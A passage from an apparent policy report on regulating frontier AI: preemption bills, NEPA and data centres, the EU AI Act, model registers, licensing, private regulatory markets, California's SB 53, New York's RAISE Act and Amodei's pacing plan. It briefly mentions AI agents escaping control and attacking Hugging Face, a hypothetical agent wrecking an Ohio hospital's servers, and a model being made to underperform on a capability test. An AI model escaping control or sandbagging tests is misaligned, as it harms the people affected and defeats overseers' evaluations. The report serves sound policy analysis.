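| June 2026 draft | Probably blocked for three years | Probably blocked for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Probably survives | Blocked |
| Floor preemption, November 2026 | Survives | Survives if a court finds it more protective |

The Ohio hospital's negligence claim should survive all four proposals, because each exempts generally applicable law. But a court would have to decide what "more protective" means. A state law that required developers to publish every incident immediately would inform the public sooner than a confidential federal report, but it might reveal a security flaw before anyone had fixed it.

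Senate negotiators have a separate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). None of these proposals had become law by early December, and pending bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control both chambers (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). This improves the prospects for floor preemption, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto.

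### Data centres and power

Opponents of AI development can use similar doctrines against the buildings and power lines it needs. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, a federal agency must study the environmental effects of a major project before approving it. The agency may still approve a harmful project if it has properly studied the harm. Opponents therefore gain mainly from the delay caused when a court finds a gap in the study and sends the agency back to fill it.

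The Supreme Court made this harder in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah, after a study of more than 3,600 pages. A lower court wanted more analysis of the drilling the railway would encourage and the refining of the oil. All eight participating justices held that the board did not have to study the effects of these separate projects, and most of them added that judges should give agencies substantial deference on how far a study must go.

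If a data centre needed a new interstate gas pipeline, the agency approving the pipeline would have to study the pipeline's effect on rivers and wetlands. Under *Seven County*, the agency might not have to study the data centre if another company was building it, and it would almost certainly not have to study what AI models trained there could do. The Supreme Court had set a similar limit in *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), where residents near Three Mile Island wanted regulators to consider the psychological harm of restarting an undamaged reactor at the plant. The Court held that this harm came from fear of a risk and was too remote from any physical change to the environment.

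Many data centres avoid federal environmental review because private companies build them on private land without a federal permit. In July 2025 Trump also ordered agencies to exempt more data centre projects from detailed study. State and local procedure may therefore matter more. In August 2025 a Virginia judge voided the rezoning for a campus of up to 37 data centres near the Manassas battlefield because the county had not properly advertised a public hearing.

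State and federal governments both regulate the power supply for data centres. States generally regulate local electricity sales and decide where power stations go, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission regulates wholesale sales and transmission between states. In November 2024 the commission voted two to one against letting a Pennsylvania nuclear plant increase its direct supply to an Amazon data centre from 300 to 480 megawatts. The majority said the grid operator had not justified the special terms it wanted. A state can refuse a power station for economic reasons. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld California's halt on new nuclear plants because its purpose was economic and not radiation safety, which federal law reserves to federal regulators.

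### Review under the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, though its developer may argue that it doesn't. The European Commission can change the threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. EU law has a limit that resembles the major questions doctrine, since the legislature must decide the "essential elements" of a law itself. But the Act expressly permits the Commission to raise or lower the threshold, and American officials would lack such permission under the FRONTIER Act.

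The Commission can also fine a developer without a jury. The developer can then ask the EU's courts to cancel or reduce the fine, but the courts may increase it instead. European judges accept precaution more openly than American ones. In *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), the EU's General Court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed although scientists had not proved that this use made human infections harder to treat. The court still required a scientific assessment and a risk that was more than hypothetical.

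Access to the courts is also unequal in Europe. A developer can challenge a decision addressed to it, usually within two months, while a citizen who wants stricter rules must normally meet the *Plaumann* test. The AI Act's rules are meant to be uniform, so France generally can't impose stricter duties on the subjects they cover, whereas an American state could under floor preemption.

### The designs most likely to survive

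A regulator has to win on every ground that could defeat its rule. Suppose the training licence has a 20% chance of surviving a challenge to the department's authority under an old statute, an 80% chance of surviving one to its reasoning, and an 80% chance of surviving one on free speech grounds. If these are independent, the licence's overall chance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 13%. A new statute that clearly authorised the licence might raise the chance on authority to 95% and the overall chance to about 61%. An agency without clear authority therefore probably gains little from improving the rest of its rule, though these numbers are invented.

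A federal statute requiring developers to register and to report facts to officials would be the legally safest design. It restricts little speech, leaves officials few contestable judgments and can protect trade secrets. The next safest is a power to stop a dangerous model for a short time, if the developer can get a prompt hearing. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce halt the development or use of a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and for a renewable 90 days on a full finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and the developer could appeal to a federal court. These limits make the power easier to defend, but because the risk must be imminent, the power might never apply to a slow loss of control.

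A full training licence is legally riskier because officials would judge each application. It could survive if Congress fixed the threshold and listed the grounds for refusal, the department judged containment rather than opinions, and courts imposed the fines. A licence under an old statute would probably fail, as would a state law banning training everywhere. A state that made containment a condition of selling AI services to its residents would have a better chance, unless Congress preempted it.

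None of these designs alone would help the teacher in Oregon if officials did nothing. The FRONTIER Act gives the developer a hearing if the Secretary stops its model, but nobody gets one if the Secretary refuses to stop a model.

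## Registration, licensing and private regulators

Officials can stop a dangerous model only if they know it exists. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed that governments start by finding out which models companies have built.

### A register of frontier models

A developer that wanted to offer a frontier model in a country would first have to tell the government:

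- how much computing power and data it used in training, and how many parameters (adjustable numbers) the model has
- what the training data were and where they came from
- which tests it ran on the model's behaviour and safety
- what it knows about the model's abilities and risks

Hadfield explains that the developer would not have to run any particular test or meet any safety standard. A company that had never tested its model for hacking ability could register it by saying so, but a company that hid a test it had run would risk a penalty. The original proposal set the registration threshold just above GPT-4, the largest model then available. Hadfield and her two co-authors chose that threshold because the government knew very little about anything beyond it, and they expected it to change.

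Only the government would see these disclosures. Hadfield compares this to tax, where officials need a company's figures but its competitors have no right to them. Confidentiality probably also makes developers franker about risks. METR's reviews suggest that confidential disclosures could reveal more than public ones, since the private version of Anthropic's risk report made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did. But outsiders couldn't tell whether officials understood the disclosures or acted on them.

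As with Hadfield's register of AI agents, commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered or face penalties, much as employers do if they fail to check that a new employee is allowed to work. Suppose the Ohio hospital uses a scheduling tool built on a frontier model. The tool could check the register each time it sent the model a request, and stop using the model if officials had suspended its registration. Officials might suspend a registration if one developer reported a dangerous ability that its competitors had not yet tested for. The method also works on foreign developers with no American assets, who could ignore a fine but would still lose their American customers.

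A sudden suspension could disrupt the hospital almost as badly as an attack, so buyers of important services would need to have a second model ready. Enforcement is also harder for open models, because a business that has downloaded the weights can run them without contacting anyone. Hadfield leaves open whether businesses should have to check the register before using these models internally.

A larger gap is that the proposal covers only models that developers want to deploy. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models, so there were no buyers to check the register and no sales for a suspension to stop. Addressing that danger would require developers to register a model when they start training it.

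### How licensing differs

Registration, licensing and public transparency all apply to driving. The state registers cars so that officials know who owns them, and it licenses drivers once they pass a test. The federal government publishes crash-test ratings so that buyers can compare cars.

The main difference between registration and licensing for AI is whether a model can be used while officials are unsure about it. If they need 90 days to evaluate a model, licensing keeps it off the market for that time, while registration lets everyone use it. Licensing therefore stops a larger number of dangerous models but also delays more harmless ones. The difference shrinks if officials often suspend registrations, and developers would then challenge registration decisions in court much as they would licensing decisions.

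A licensing agency also has to be able to judge whether a product is safe. In 2017 the Federal Aviation Administration approved Boeing's 737 MAX after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, and two crashes then killed 346 people. That agency had decades of experience and published engineering science to rely on, while an AI agency would start with much less. This is a good reason to begin with a register, whose staff would learn about the technology by reading every developer's disclosures.

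### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have a proposal for governments that lack the expertise to write detailed rules. They call it a regulatory market, and it would work as follows:

1. The government sets an outcome, for example that AI models must not make it easier for terrorists to build a biological weapon than existing tools do.
2. It licenses several private regulators, which may be businesses or nonprofits.
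3. Each developer must sign up with one of them or face a penalty.
4. The private regulator turns the outcome into specific requirements, and tests whether the developer meets them.
5. The government audits the private regulators and takes away the licence of any whose methods don't achieve the outcome.

Developers already hire outside companies to probe their models for dangerous behaviour, but no government licenses those companies. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers, works under a government agency's supervision but has no competitors. Hadfield wants competition among private regulators because it would draw investment into better ways of testing AI. Private regulators could also pay staff more than governments can. Bullock mentions that Meta has offered AI researchers pay packages worth ten figures.

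### Shopping for the easiest regulator

A developer that can choose its regulator may choose the most lenient one. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues found in 2013 that these auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit for particles, when 59% were. The researchers ran an experiment in which they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became much more truthful, and the factories polluted less. The experiment made these changes together, so it can't show whether rechecking alone would have been enough. A regulatory market could adopt the rechecking but not the random assignment, because developers in such a market must be able to choose their regulators.

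European rules on medical devices come closer to Hadfield's model, because governments authorise private bodies that compete to certify manufacturers. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that the company PIP had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, the private body PIP had chosen, had approved PIP's quality system. The EU responded by supervising these bodies more strictly, but it kept the competition between them.

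Hadfield's reply is that a private regulator loses its whole business if the government finds that it has failed. Suppose a regulator could earn an extra $20 million a year by being lenient, and its licence is worth $200 million. Leniency pays unless the yearly chance of losing the licence is above 10%. If officials acted only after a catastrophe, and lenient regulation led to one every 200 years, that chance would be 0.5% and the expected loss only $1 million a year. So officials would have to check the regulators' work directly, for example by submitting a model they knew to be dangerous and seeing whether the regulator noticed.

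The small number of frontier developers makes this harder. If five developers shared three regulators, each regulator would depend heavily on one or two clients, and officials might hesitate to close a regulator because its clients could not quickly move to another. Hadfield accepts that the market needs both enough customers and rules that make it easy to switch regulators. A regulatory market might work better for AI used to screen job applicants, because thousands of employers use it.

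### Capture and missing measures

Capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. Hadfield argues that private regulators are probably no more prone to capture than public ones, and may be less prone. They would have their own income and experts, so developers would find it harder to mislead them, and each regulator would have a reason to report a competitor that misrepresented risks. But a developer could still try to capture the government office that issues the licences, and Hadfield agrees that the whole model depends on that office.

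Both kinds of regulator would recruit from the same small group of experts. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on implementing California's SB 53, lists one contributor who has since joined Anthropic, an adviser who has joined OpenAI, and another contributor who now works at the state office that receives incident reports. None of this is improper, but it makes it hard to write strict conflict-of-interest rules that don't exclude most of the people who understand the technology.

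A more basic difficulty is measuring how well a private regulator works. American drivers have about 13 deaths per billion miles. If a fleet of driverless cars covered a billion miles with three deaths, officials could be fairly confident that its regulator was doing well. But a good regulator of biological risks and a bad one would probably both have a record of no attacks. Officials would have to judge the quality of their tests instead, which requires much of the knowledge that governments lack. As Cotra notes, nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control.

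Hadfield answers that somebody has to invent these tests, and that a market would pay for the research. This is plausible for biology, where researchers can compare what novices achieve with and without a model's help. For loss of control, a regulator could sell a cheap test that doesn't work, and neither its clients nor the government would know. The government should therefore start with outcomes it can already measure. Even then it must first make political choices, such as which of several statistical measures of bias in hiring to use, since a system that satisfies one may fail another.

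No government appears to have adopted the full private-regulator model. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill that stalled, came close. It would have had the state authorise private bodies to certify AI models, and an early version gave certified developers some protection in lawsuits. Certification would have been voluntary, so a developer whose model failed certification could still have released it.

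### California, New York and the EU

The laws enacted so far mostly require developers to disclose information. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls this "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and impose their strictest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. The EU column covers only the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which the European Commission enforces.

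| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives confidential information? | California's Office of Emergency Services | A new state office called DIGIT | The Commission's AI Office |
| Who can enforce the duties? | The state attorney general | The state attorney general | The Commission |
| What is the maximum penalty? | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
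| Can private parties sue? | Only whistleblowers, over retaliation | No | The Act itself gives them no such right |

New York opened its registration website on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The state registers companies rather than individual models, and buyers don't have to check the register, so it lacks the off-switch that Hadfield describes. The EU's system is closer to what Hadfield describes. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the Act's computing threshold, and the Commission publishes a list of models that pose systemic risk. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

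California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. California officials may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, as DWT's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. Large developers also submit confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, according to Sidley's *Cal SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers*. This partly fills the gap in Hadfield's register.

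State officials will receive fewer reports of near misses. A California Assembly analysis says legislators narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and loss of control over a model counts as one if it causes death or bodily injury. If the agent in Ohio wrecked the hospital's servers but every diverted patient recovered, that category would not apply, though another might. Officials would learn most from escapes that hurt nobody, because they could still prevent the next escape.

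The state penalties are small. California's legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports the fines New York settled on after a similar cut. A company that saved $20 million by breaking a duty once would still be $19 million ahead after paying California's largest fine. A prosecutor might find several violations, and bad publicity also costs money, but for a large company the EU's penalty of 3% of worldwide turnover is a much stronger deterrent.

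SB 53 makes some voluntary promises enforceable. Under § 22757.15 of the California Business and Professions Code, a large developer can be liable for failing to follow its own published safety framework. But the developer writes the framework and may weaken it if it publishes the change and the reasons for it. That publication requirement would have given Nathan Calvin an explanation when Anthropic dropped a commitment, but no way to restore it.

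Whistleblowers who sue under California's SB 53 can get only injunctions and legal fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), so an engineer fired for reporting a danger might get her job back but no damages under the act. In both California and New York, enforcement of developers' other duties depends on the priorities of one elected official, the attorney general. On 17 November, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, set up a unit to enforce the state's RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). In the EU, approved consumer organisations can bring collective actions in national courts over breaches that harm consumers.

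### Amodei's plan

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines federal legislation that would go further than any of these state laws. The plan has five parts, and each combines a duty or limit with an institution to apply it:

| Part | Duty or limit | Institution it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess each new frontier model when training or internal use begins, and disclose serious incidents | Evaluators or regulators who can receive the sensitive details |
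| Testing | Submit models to mandatory tests | Government or licensed private testers, and officials who can block a model |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders roughly the access an employee has | Independent evaluators inside each company |
| Speed limit | Wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors | An agency that can lengthen the wait |
| Pacing | Moderate the whole industry's rate of progress | Someone to measure that progress |

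Only the last two parts directly limit the speed of development. The testing part could also block a model, but its standard is "an unacceptable risk to the public", which leaves most of the decision to officials. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the power to block models but thinks disputed judgments are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so weak. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research.

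Amodei's September essay compared METR's monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. The November version of the plan answers this objection, since it would make evaluators compulsory and let a government act on what they found.

The waiting period looks easier to enforce than the ban on unacceptable risks, because an evaluator inside the company can see which models its researchers use. A developer might avoid the wait by releasing ten small improvements, none of which made a model "significantly" more capable. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, a median result from an uncertain model. Anthropic has voluntarily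 adopted a 14-day wait, which Lifland estimates would delay the same milestone by about two weeks if it continued. The company has also postponed training its next model from November to January, but Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei would let states go further than federal law in most areas and would keep existing tort liability. Developers would be liable when they failed to take reasonable care, a negligence standard rather than the strict liability that Weil wants. Complying with the new rules would not protect them from lawsuits.

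### Building capacity before the risks are clear

Bullock's essay on radical optionality summarises a longer one written with Christoph Winter. Bullock and Winter argue that nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive or how dangerous it will be, and that some preparations are worthwhile in nearly every case. Besides the reporting rules and technical staff mentioned earlier, they recommend better security at AI companies, more independent testing, and caution about preempting state laws.

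The case for setting up an agency before binding limits are needed is stronger if institutions take a long time to build. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes politics as very slow. Suppose an agency takes three years to set up, and Congress decides in 2030 that it needs binding limits. An agency begun in 2027 could apply them at once. If Congress had waited until 2030 to begin, no one could enforce the limits until 2033.

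Libertarians object that an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Bullock admits that officials might abuse the powers, but thinks companies could also benefit, because if an accident led the public to demand regulation, a competent agency could write a narrower rule than a panicked legislature would.

People who want binding limits immediately have a more serious objection: the evidence may come too late. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. From that point of view, spending three years hiring staff and reading reports lets development continue for three more years. Another worry is that a legislature might pass a disclosure law and consider the matter settled, though California's experience doesn't clearly support this. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, a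 year before he signed the disclosure law, SB 53. Singer and colleagues themselves write that SB 53 should not be the final chapter.

Legislators could reduce the delay by deciding in advance when a limit will take effect. For example, a statute could start Amodei's waiting period automatically once licensed testers found that a model could do most of an AI researcher's job, unless Congress voted to postpone it. Congress would then choose the threshold before any company had a finished model to defend. The testers would still need a reliable measure of research ability, and a developer close to the threshold would have a strong reason to make its model do badly on the test.
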